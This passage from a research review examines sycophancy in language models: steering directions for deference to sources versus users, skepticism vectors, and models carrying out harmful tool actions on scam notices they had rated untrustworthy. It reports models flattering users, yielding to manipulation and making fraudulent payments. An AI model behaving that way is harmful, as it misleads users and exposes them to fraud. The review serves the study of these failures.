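Kumar and Chopra looked for directions in the five open-weight models, which have 20 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for prompts with no note (μ_N), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (μ_C), and with the same source endorsing the wrong one (μ_W). The authority direction is the average shift that an endorsement causes, scaled to length 1:

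$$v_{\text{auth}} \propto (\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N)$$

Pooling correct and wrong endorsements keeps the direction from simply representing wrong answers. It still represents the presence of an endorsement as well as its authority, because the comparison prompts contain no endorsement at all. The source and user directions use wrong answers only:

$$v_{\text{src}} \propto \mu_W^{\text{source}} - \mu_N \qquad v_{\text{usr}} \propto \mu_W^{\text{user}} - \mu_N$$

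Adding the authority direction to prompts without a note flipped 59% of correct answers in OLMo-3.1, 33% in GPT-OSS, 19% in OLMo-2 and 16% in Qwen3.5. Directions computed from shuffled labels had no such effect. Kumar and Chopra conclude that the direction is a cause of the behavior. But these prompts contain no endorsement, so a model that had only become more deferential would have nothing to defer to. The direction may also make the model less likely to keep its own answer, which in a two-option question means choosing the other one.

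Removing directions is a more informative test because the endorsement stays in the prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of wrong answers.

| Model | Source direction removed: source prompts | Source direction removed: user prompts | User direction removed: source prompts | User direction removed: user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
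| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | −65.9 | −46.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each removal reduced deference to its own kind of speaker more than the other removal did. This double dissociation rules out a single level of deference for both kinds of speaker.

Kumar and Chopra count OLMo-3.1 as a third case, but the table doesn't support this as clearly. Removing the source direction reduced deference to the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. A single general level of deference could explain the results if removing the source direction lowers it more than removing the user direction does, and the source note is so persuasive that the smaller reduction doesn't change its effect. A separate run at an earlier layer did show the full crossover in OLMo-3.1, though only its summary figures survive.

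### How nearly parallel directions can have different effects

The source and user directions are almost parallel, with cosines of 0.914 in Qwen3.5, 0.901 in OLMo-3.1 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS at the layers in the table. It seems odd, then, that removing one leaves so much of the other's effect.

A two-number example shows how this can happen. Let the first number represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and let the second be positive if that was a source and negative if it was the user. A source note shifts the activation by (0.978, 0.207) and a user's claim shifts it by (0.978, −0.207). The cosine between these shifts is 0.914, as in Qwen3.5. Removing the user direction from the source note's shift gives

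$$(0.978,\ 0.207) - 0.914 \times (0.978,\ -0.207) \approx (0.084,\ 0.396)$$

The first number falls nearly to zero, but the second almost doubles. If later layers mainly use the second number to determine whether the model follows a source, the model will keep deferring. Removing the source direction instead leaves (0, 0), so none of the note's effect remains.

Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions consist mostly of a shared component that represents the presence of an endorsement, and that the small remainder carries the effect specific to each cue. They present this as an interpretation, since they did not remove the two components separately. For it to hold in GPT-OSS, the model would have to be very sensitive to that remainder. The two directions have a cosine of 0.995, so removing the user direction leaves only a tenth of the source note's shift, yet source deference fell by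 just 9 points.

### The attribution patch

Removing a direction might disrupt more than the model's record of who made the claim. Kumar and Chopra therefore built a second intervention, the attribution patch, from the difference between the two cues alone. Using 800 prompts, they averaged activations over all the words of the cue and subtracted the average for neutral prompts. This gave a source shift *s* and a user shift *u*. They then took out whatever the difference between *s* and *u* had in common with their average:

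$$m = \frac{s+u}{2}, \qquad d = (s-u) - \frac{(s-u)\cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m$$

Adding *d*, suitably scaled, at every word of the cue should make a user's claim look more like a source's without changing the prompt, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

In the main test, the prompt introduced the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user" and then quoted the same false claim. Compliance was 20 points higher for the expert source in Qwen3.5, 50 points higher in GPT-OSS and 34 points higher in OLMo-3.1. Patching source prompts toward the user closed 55% to 61% of these gaps, and patching user prompts toward the source raised compliance by similar amounts. The effect went in the predicted direction at all five neighboring layers tested in each model and with two other wordings. In Qwen3.5, patching random stretches of text changed compliance by at most about half a point.

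This is good evidence that the models use something that differs between the two cues. It needn't be the speaker's identity, because the source was also described as verified and expert while the user was not. Kumar and Chopra also say the contrast doesn't isolate identity. The patch also changes a cue, not the model's standing tendency to defer.

### Where the directions transfer and where they fail

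For practical use, Kumar and Chopra subtracted the authority direction's small overlap with the model's general assistant persona, then removed the direction. The rate of wrong answers after a source note fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS and from 83.4% to 64.0% in OLMo-3.1. Removing the same direction, computed from trivia, also lowered Qwen3.5's rate on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 57.3% to 4.5%.

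Some of these recoveries are only partial. In one reply, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added the correct year after an answer marker, and the scoring software counted the reply as correct.

The source direction also transferred to notes placed in a system message or a retrieved document. Removing the direction in these settings lowered wrong answers by 20 to 31 points, compared with 57 to 70 points for the ordinary note. These prompts only imitated retrieval, and no model searched for anything.

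In another test, a user repeated a false assumption over five turns. Adding the authority direction raised the share of dialogues in which the model gave in from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. The changes in the other three models were within the margin of error. Kumar and Chopra attribute the increases to the shared endorsement component. But in a GPT-OSS example in the paper, the steered model fell into repetitive loops, so part of the increase may have occurred because steering damaged the model's ability to respond coherently.

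A vector built from ordinary examples of sycophancy lowered source deference by only 3 to 17 points. But it lowered deference to users by at most 2.8 points, so the result doesn't show that source deference persists when deference to users is reduced.

The method had different problems in two models. Gemma-4 often followed the verified source, and its activations moved along the authority direction as the wording grew stronger, but removing the direction only lowered wrong answers from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it initially appeared to flip 10.6% of answers, but a rerun gave 1.7%. The direction apparently encodes an endorsement without controlling the model's response to it. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant-persona direction at the tested layer cut source deference by 70 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did. Kumar and Chopra therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their causal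 claim. In the three models they kept, removing the persona direction had almost no effect.

Removing the authority direction had no detectable effect on 300 general-knowledge questions or 200 mathematical word problems. But the samples were small, and the confidence intervals include losses of roughly 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

### Whether a steered model still learns from a correct source

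Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models still benefit from correct sources after steering, which matters more for the method's usefulness than the capability checks do. All their removal tests used a source that was wrong. Ignoring a source improves accuracy only when the source is less accurate than the model. Qwen3.5 answers about 75% of the trivia questions correctly by itself, but it would score 90% if it always followed a source that was right 90% of the time.

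Removing the authority direction should also weaken the effect of correct endorsements, because the direction is computed partly from them. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a one-dimensional subspace that helps models choose between the context and their prior knowledge. If the authority direction overlaps with such a subspace, removing it would make a model less responsive to context in general.

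Shapira and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They measured how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user or by a credible source. For half the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the endorsed answer was right. Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, following the user 21% of the time against Sonnet's 78%, but it also followed the credible source far less often, 27% of the time against 98%.

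Such a difference could arise because one model is more confident in its answers, so the researchers also compared each model with and without measures against sycophancy. The measures were instructions that mentioned only the user and, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, activation steering. They lowered deference to credible sources as well as to users, and the two drops correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones. In open-weight models, deleting a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources.

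This finding and the separate source and user directions can both hold, though they seem to conflict. A correlation doesn't measure the relative size of the drops. If every measure cut deference to users by four times as many points as deference to sources, the correlation would be perfect and the measures would still be fairly selective. The shared weights could also be needed to process any endorsement, whoever makes it, while the directions distinguish the speakers.

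A direct test would be to repeat the removal experiment on questions the model gets wrong, with the source giving the right answer. If the model rejected correct and incorrect endorsements equally, steering would have made it less likely to believe sources without making it better at telling correct endorsements from incorrect ones.

### Levels of expertise

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the rank of the person endorsing an answer. They tested 11 models with up to 32 billion weights on questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each prompt ended with a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B."

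Correct hints generally helped more, and wrong hints hurt more, when they came from a higher-ranked source. On medical licensing questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was right 54% of the time without a hint. A physician's correct hint raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points. A physician's wrong hint lowered it by 36 points, and the model became more confident in its wrong answers. A first-year student's wrong hint lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but a correct hint from the student lowered it by 13.

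Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are as susceptible as other models. But they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without letting the model reason first, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

They derived their steering vector from writing style by writing correct answers in the manner of an expert and of a novice, without mentioning either, and taking the difference between the average activations. Subtracting this vector restored much of the accuracy lost to a wrong hint attributed to a physician. The vector was made from style but affects the response to a job title, which suggests that style and job titles share a representation of expertise. However, they report no comparison with random vectors, and they did not test whether correct hints still helped after steering.

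Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, got a different result from averaged directions. They used medical questions and three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. For each question *q*, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with a physician's wrong hint, at the last token of the prompt:

$$v^{(q)} = h_q^{\text{physician}} - h_q^{\text{baseline}}$$

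Adding each question's own vector to its baseline activation flipped 63% to 82% of the answers that the hint had flipped. Adding the average of these vectors flipped at most 7%, no better than a random vector. Joswin and colleagues infer that models have no general "trust more" direction and that simple steering can't remove this kind of deference.

A direction for trusting a source could still exist earlier in the model and be missing from the averages that Joswin and colleagues computed. Adding *v*⁽*q*⁾ to the baseline activation exactly reproduces the activation from the hinted prompt, including the hinted letter. Averaging across questions mostly cancels the letters, so the averaged vector doesn't favor any particular wrong answer. Joswin and colleagues also took the vector from the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one, and the model may already have processed the source's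 credibility by then. Kumar and Chopra's removals worked on prompts that still contained the endorsed answer, and in Qwen3.5 they worked at layer 5.

They also report that authority erases the correct answer. Probes that identified the correct letter over 90% of the time without a hint fell to about 5% on flipped questions in Gemma-2-9B, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But without a hint, the correct letter was usually also the letter the model was about to give, so the probes may have learned to predict the model's answer. Such probes would fail in the same way even if the model kept the correct answer elsewhere. In one of their examples, Gemma still reasons correctly about the physiology after the hint and then picks an option that contradicts it.

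By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any of seven models, and that the models' activations hardly distinguished experts from beginners. Joswin and colleagues point out that the study paired experts with questions at random, so a specialist in one subject might vouch for an answer in another. Users in the study also stated their own expertise, while the physician's opinion came in the third person. Grammatical person alone is unlikely to explain the physician's stronger influence, because Wang and colleagues found more agreement with "I believe" than with "They believe". A claim of expertise might still be more credible in the third person.

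### Acting on notices the model distrusts

An assistant with tools can act on what it reads, for example by sending money or changing a calendar, and trivia questions don't measure this. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices, such as a bank's demand for a one-time code or an announcement of a changed meeting place, each with a genuine counterpart. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice called for, and the model could do so with simulated tools.

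| Model | Harmful action, no rating step | Harmful action after rating | Harmful action when rated 3 or lower | Genuine requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

The models frequently acted on notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Rating the notices also changed the models' behavior, since leaving out this step raised harmful action by 15 points on average.

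Compliance depended heavily on the kind of action requested. Gemini refused every request for a payment or credentials but carried out 48% of those about schedules, places and procedures, although it rated the latter only 1.7 for credibility on average. Acting on a doubtful change of venue may be sensible when the user has asked for it and little seems to be at stake. The experiment also counted an action as harmful even if the model warned the user while taking it.

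Credulity in judgment and credulity in action appear to be separate traits, since each can change without a similar change in the other. Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to 395 notices without altering their content. Average credibility ratings fell by almost a full point, but harmful action fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Changing the user's request had a larger effect on action, although it could not affect the ratings, which the models had given before seeing the request. When the user just forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it as it saw best, harmful action fell to 54% of its former level. Among notices the models distrusted, it fell from 67% to 27%. Genuine actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less ready to act on any notice.

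Judgment and action are therefore distinct but connected in these models. Higher ratings went with more harmful action in four of the five models, and reminding the models of their ratings reduced harmful action by 16 points. Action also depends on how ready the model is to do what the user asks and on how risky the action looks. A credulity direction computed from ratings could miss both factors.

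Defenses show the same gap between recognizing false notices and declining to act on them. A short warning about fraud made all five models better at telling false notices from genuine ones, yet Qwen3-14B still acted on nearly all the false ones. In Gemini, the warning cut harmful action from 29% to 7%, but also cut action on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. Training Llama-3.1-8B to decline false notices was more selective. The trained model took the harmful action on 27% of real scams and false claims, compared with 78% for the original, and still completed 97% of genuine requests. Without the rating step, its rate of harmful action rose to 71%.

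A model can fail to use its own assessment even when it only has to answer a question. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion weights identified the more reliable of two sources at least 99% of the time, but swapping the sources' track records changed their final choices by at most 4 points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can check a proposed answer, explicitly reject it, and still let it determine the final answer.

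Kanaan and colleagues did not examine activations, and Kumar and Chopra did not test whether removing a source direction changes what an agent does next. Nobody has yet shown that a direction which stops a model from repeating a false claim would also stop it from making a fraudulent payment.

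## Skepticism: better judgment or more disagreement

A developer who wants a less credulous model could steer it toward doubt. If the steered model then accepts fewer false claims, it may have become better at telling true claims from false ones (discrimination, d′), or it may only have raised its threshold for accepting any claim (c). Researchers also have to test it with users who are right to find out which.

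### Testing both sides of a topic

For *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) wrote pairs of contradictory statements on 25 topics, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round. In each prompt, Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, presented one statement as the user's opinion, and asked whether the model agreed. Buchan sampled 20 replies to each statement.

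Asking about both sides of a topic shows whether the model has a view of its own or just agrees with the user. The unsteered model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to prefer books. On seven topics, which Buchan classed as sycophantic, it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. For example, it told cat lovers that cats make better pets and dog lovers that dogs do. Six of the seven topics are matters of taste, and the other is whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs.

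The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones, at layer 8. Adding it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from 93%, and agreement with well-established true statements by 14%, from 96%. The 14% figure appears to exclude the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not coexist, which the model had accepted only 55% of the time. Over all six true statements, agreement fell by 20%, to 72%. The reductions for sycophantic topics and true statements differed by 75 points with the steering vector, but by only 7 with a random vector tested on some of the items.

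This vector also reduced agreement with true statements, and did so more when there was little sycophancy to remove. A test of sycophantic opinions alone would have missed this and made the vector look almost completely successful. Without steering, the model agreed on three sycophantic topics 93% of the time when Buchan told it to act as a friend, but only 5% of the time when simply asked whether it agreed. Steering at half strength lowered agreement with three true statements to 97% under the friend prompt, and from 100% to 70% under the plain question. Each figure for true statements comes from only 30 replies, but they suggest that a developer who left the vector on for ordinary questions would lose correct answers and barely reduce sycophancy.

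### What steering did to discrimination

We can roughly estimate d′ and c from the six factual topics. Suppose agreement with true claims falls from 90% to 72%, while agreement with false claims stays at 5%.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 90% | 5% | 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.9 | (1.64 − 1.28)/2 ≈ 0.2 |
| After steering | 72% | 5% | 0.58 + 1.64 ≈ 2.2 | (1.64 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.5 |

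On these figures, the model has become more reluctant to agree and also worse at telling true claims from false ones.

The evidence is fairly strong that the threshold rose, but not that discrimination fell, because d′ is very sensitive to a few replies when rates are near zero. With six false claims and 20 replies to each, a change in the threshold alone would have reduced agreement with false claims from 5% to about 1%, or from six replies to one. In the actual data, the unsteered model agreed with only one of the six false claims, and in only 6% of replies, so acceptance of false claims had almost no room to fall. A fairer test would use falsehoods that the model often accepts.

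### Two kinds of agreement and one vector

Steering affected sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement, but the steering vector aligned about equally with the activations behind each. Buchan compared activations recorded just before the model agreed, 149 from sycophantic topics and 54 from true statements, and used the ten directions along which each group varied most to define a subspace for that group. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the two subspaces had an overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.32 when the same activations were divided at random. The sycophantic subspace contained 31% of the steering vector's squared length, and the factual one contained 33%.

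Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently but that this vector can't target either one. The equal projections support the claim about the vector. The claim about the model is less certain because the groups also differ in topic. One covers things like pets and seasons, and the other things like vaccines and the Moon landing. A random division puts every topic in both halves, so the low overlap between the groups could reflect their topics instead. Assigning whole topics to the halves at random would be a better comparison.

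The equal projections also don't explain the uneven effect. Buchan suggests that the difference might develop while the model writes its reply, or that individual attention heads might carry a distinction that blurs in the residual stream. But about two-thirds of the replies began with "yes" or "no", which leaves little time for a difference to develop.

A simpler explanation is that, before steering, the model was more likely to agree with facts than its measured agreement rates show. Suppose steering divides the odds of a "yes" by 150 for every statement. A statement with a 95% chance of a "yes" (odds of 19 to 1) would fall to 11%, while one with a 99.9% chance (999 to 1) would fall only to 87%. Twenty replies are too few to distinguish reliably between those starting points. Buchan rules out a uniform push toward disagreement because the two groups started at similar rates, but such a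 push could still produce very unequal drops. If so, most of the lost factual agreement should come from the claims about vaccines and dinosaurs, which the model accepted least often before steering.

The lower of a topic's two starting rates also predicted the size of its drop, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones. Part of this correlation is built in, because a topic where the model agrees with both sides has more agreement to lose. Still, a developer could use the lower rate to estimate where steering will have the most effect before trying it.

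### Steering toward a skeptic

Buchan's vector came from agreement itself. A vector for a skeptical character might be more discriminating, since a good skeptic accepts well-supported claims. Kelkar and colleagues compared ready-made vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a vector built specifically from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. In each of the 300 philosophical test questions, the user stated a view and the model chose between two answers.

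Their main measure was the log ratio of the probability of the answer matching the user's view to the probability of the other answer. The table also shows how often the model chose the matching answer, with changes in percentage points.

| | Gemma 2 27B: log ratio | Gemma 2 27B: matching answers | Qwen 3 32B: log ratio | Qwen 3 32B: matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered level | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
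| Change with purpose-built vector | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Change with Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Change with Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Change with Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average change with ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Measured by the log ratio, the three roles had 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. By the number of answers changed, the ranking reverses, with about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The judge role in particular greatly reduced Qwen's confidence in the agreeable answer but seldom changed its choice.

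Some of the effect in Qwen comes from steering with any vector at all. Random vectors of the same size lowered its log ratio by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied so widely that those of the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. In Gemma, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. The purpose-built vector stood out from random vectors no more than the roles did in Qwen, so its result there is also weak evidence of a specific effect.

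Philosophical questions have no agreed correct answers, so these results show that steering reduced agreement with the user, but not that it improved judgment. Steering lowered the share of Gemma's answers that matched the user's opinion to about 50%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score 50%, but so would one that always picked the first option, and unsteered Gemma had a 93% bias toward that option.

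To check whether steering made Qwen disagree indiscriminately, Kelkar and colleagues gave it eight true claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element". The correct fact was visible in all 16 replies with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector, the purpose-built vector and no steering. With Devil's Advocate, it was visible in 13 replies, and the other three were unclear. An AI grader made these judgments and was told which vector had produced each reply. Most of the saved replies were cut off at 500 characters.

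This is reassuring but weak evidence. The unsteered model already had a perfect score, so the test could not show an improvement in discrimination. Sixteen successes are also compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%, more than the 14% loss Buchan found on true statements. The grader checked for the correct fact rather than agreement, so a reply could open with "I must respectfully disagree" and still count as correct.

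Kelkar and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that role vectors preserved accuracy when the user was right and that the purpose-built vector did not. The revised paper no longer claims this advantage for role vectors, because the original keyword scoring was misleading. It had classed a reply generated with the purpose-built vector as hedging, although the reply clearly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

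### Role names don't predict the effect

Gemma became less sycophantic when steered toward two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them. Since even random vectors reduced agreement in Qwen, the direction that worked there may reveal little about how the model represents these roles. Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of the averages above, so those averages describe three selected roles rather than critical roles in general.

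If skepticism and agreeableness were opposite ends of one scale, steering toward agreeable roles should increase sycophancy. In Gemma, steering toward Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the log ratio by between −0.05 and +0.10, much less than the critical roles did. Qwen was not a fair test because it already agreed with the user 84% of the time, the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself in loops, and the tuning procedure selected steering away from the other two roles.

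The role names don't predict which vectors are similar, either. In Gemma, the Judge vector is closer to Peacekeeper, with a cosine of 0.65, than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate, yet it reduced the log ratio about ten times as much as Peacekeeper did. All the role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one. A developer therefore can't predict a vector's effect on agreement from its label.

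### Why steering was more selective elsewhere

Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success at changing sycophantic agreement without affecting other behaviors. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Buchan's model, their vector changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 7.1 percentage points across layers and the next most affected behavior by 0.6. Nobody has tested the differences between the two experiments one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

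The choice of contrast probably matters most. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared replies that endorse a false claim with all other replies, including those that endorse a true one, so their vector can capture what distinguishes agreeing with a false claim from agreeing with a true one. Buchan compared agreeing replies with disagreeing ones. When the model agrees that the Earth is round and disagrees that it is flat, both replies are correct. Subtracting one average from the other therefore largely removes whatever marks a reply as correct and leaves mostly agreement in general.

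Buchan's contrast also mixes facts with matters of taste. In Llama-3.1-8B, Baez and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, so a vector computed from both would fit neither very well. If Llama-3-8B resembles its successor in this respect, the mixture made Buchan's vector less precise.

The layer at which steering is applied may matter too. Sycophantic and genuine agreement share a direction in early layers and separate in later ones, and Buchan steered at layer 8. In Qwen3-30B, the selective effects that Vennemeyer and colleagues found began around layer 20. But steering at a later layer isn't enough by itself, because a vector like Buchan's was still unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

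The difference between the two experiments may also be smaller than it looks. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly increased sycophantic agreement, and their one attempt to suppress it on harder questions had a small effect. They showed that steering can be somewhat selective, but not that a selective vector can remove most of a model's sycophancy. Researchers could settle this by computing both contrasts in one model, at the same layers, and testing each on both sides of every topic.

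### Valid correction and manipulation

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used prompts, without steering, to test how seven models respond when a user challenges an answer the model has already given. They asked each model questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept only the questions it answered the same way four times. A simulated user then pressed the model to change right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones. The user gave no argument and relied on insistence, claimed expertise or a cited textbook.

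In this design, H is the share of valid corrections that the model accepts, and F is the share of manipulations it accepts. d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8 for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, and below 0.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to at least 96% of challenges whether the user was right or wrong, so its rates are too close to 100% to give a reliable d′.

Citations made four models worse at telling corrections from manipulation. DeepSeek accepted 97% of wrong answers that cited an invented textbook and 93% of right answers that cited a real one. More forceful wording did little to make models give in, and the two GPT-6 models gave in less often when the wording was stronger.

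These d′ values may partly measure confidence. Models are probably less confident in the answers they get wrong, so they might yield more on those questions whatever the user proposes. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Pressing models toward a second wrong answer on questions they had already got wrong would show how much confidence affects the d′ values.

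They also tested a prompt telling the model to re-check its answer when the user insisted or claimed expertise, and to change it only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. A second prompt only warned the model not to simply agree with the user. The table shows results when the user claimed expertise.

| Model and prompt | Valid corrections accepted | Manipulations accepted | d′ | c |
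|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, ordinary prompt | 60.8% | 6.7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, re-check | 31.9% | 0.7% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary prompt | 98.6% | 97.3% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short warning | 96.5% | 78.7% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, re-check | 38.0% | 10.7% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3B, ordinary prompt | 87.6% | 62.0% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3B, re-check | 86.7% | 78.0% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

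The re-check prompt made GPT-6 Luna reject nearly all manipulation, but also about half of the valid corrections it had previously accepted. In Llama, the short warning and the re-check prompt gave almost the same d′ but very different thresholds. Ministral 3B accepted more manipulation than before. The only improvement in discrimination that held up against both other prompts was in Llama when the user cited a textbook. In that case, d′ was 1.25, compared with 0.27 under the ordinary prompt and 0.33 with the short warning.

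Whether a higher threshold is worth having depends on how often users are right. For GPT-6 Luna, the re-check prompt saves about 6 right answers per 100 manipulations and loses about 29 corrections per 100 valid challenges. If a share *p* of challenges is valid, the prompt improves the final answers only when

$$6.0\,(1 - p) > 28.9\,p$$

This requires *p* to be below about 17%. For Llama, which gave in to almost everybody, the threshold is about 59%. A prompt that improves one model's accuracy could therefore reduce another's with the same users.

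Other instructions to be skeptical have had mixed effects. Kanaan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of AI-generated narratives and genuine public information. In Llama-3.1-8B, examples of misleading content raised the threshold by about 0.3 and left AUROC almost unchanged, and an unrelated message had the same effect. A general instruction to be skeptical raised GPT-OSS-20B's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82. An audit of 150 of the generated narratives found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false, so the higher AUROC shows that the model better distinguished generated text from genuine information, but not that it better distinguished false claims from true ones.

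### The same problem in people

Training people to resist misinformation can also make them more cautious about believing news without making them much better at telling true from fake. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) found this by reanalyzing most experiments on the Bad News game. In one experiment with 1,216 players, listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, the effect on caution was 0.37 standard deviations, while the effect on telling true from fake was 0.02.

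One of the exceptions had a problem similar to that of Buchan's factual items. Players had rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before the game, so those ratings had little room to rise. Seabrooke and colleagues also point out that most people see more true news than false, so an intervention that makes them distrust both would probably do more harm than good.

Feedback might help people tell true from false information where warnings don't. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added practice with feedback to the inoculation game. In an experiment with 2,558 people, those who did the exercises became slightly more discerning (effect size 0.06). Those who only played the game did not, and they shifted toward caution about twice as much.

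## What a model's stated confidence represents

A model should be easier to persuade when it was only guessing, so judging whether it is credulous requires knowing how confident it was initially. Researchers can ask the model, but its reply is only one of four things they call confidence.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer |
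| Internal accuracy signal | The output of a probe trained to predict from activations whether the model answers correctly |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right |
| Readiness to commit | Whether the model gives its answer when it could also abstain |

A model's output probabilities, activations, stated confidence and decision to abstain can all imply different levels of confidence. For example, a model could assign 95% probability to an option, have activations typical of questions it gets right 40% of the time, state that its answer is 80% likely to be right, and still decline to give that answer when allowed to abstain.

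Token probabilities are often too extreme to read as chances of being right. Researchers correct this by dividing the model's scores *z* for the possible answers by a constant *T*, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Scores of 4 and 0 for two options give probabilities of 98% and 2% when *T* is 1, but 73% and 27% when *T* is 4. The researchers choose *T* on a separate set of questions so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy as closely as possible.

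### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

When asked what year London hosted the Summer Olympics, a model that knows the history might split its probability evenly among 1908, 1948 and 2012. When asked for the birth year of an obscure athlete, the same model might split its probability evenly among three guesses. The token probabilities look the same, but in the first case the question is ambiguous, while in the second the model doesn't know the answer. The model should list the dates or ask which one the user means in the first case, and look up the answer or abstain in the second.

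Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, use a measure called semantic entropy, which avoids a different problem with token probability. A model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, and semantic entropy ignores such splits. Researchers sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute

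$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*. But the Olympic dates and the guessed birth years both give log 3, or about 1.10, so this measure doesn't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance either. A model that always replies "I don't know" even gets an entropy of zero. Ji and colleagues leave open how models represent uncertainty from these different causes.

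### Known and unknown entities

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports an early finding specifically about missing knowledge. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active almost only on known entities and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

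Adding the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama-3.1-8B. The interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations they changed.

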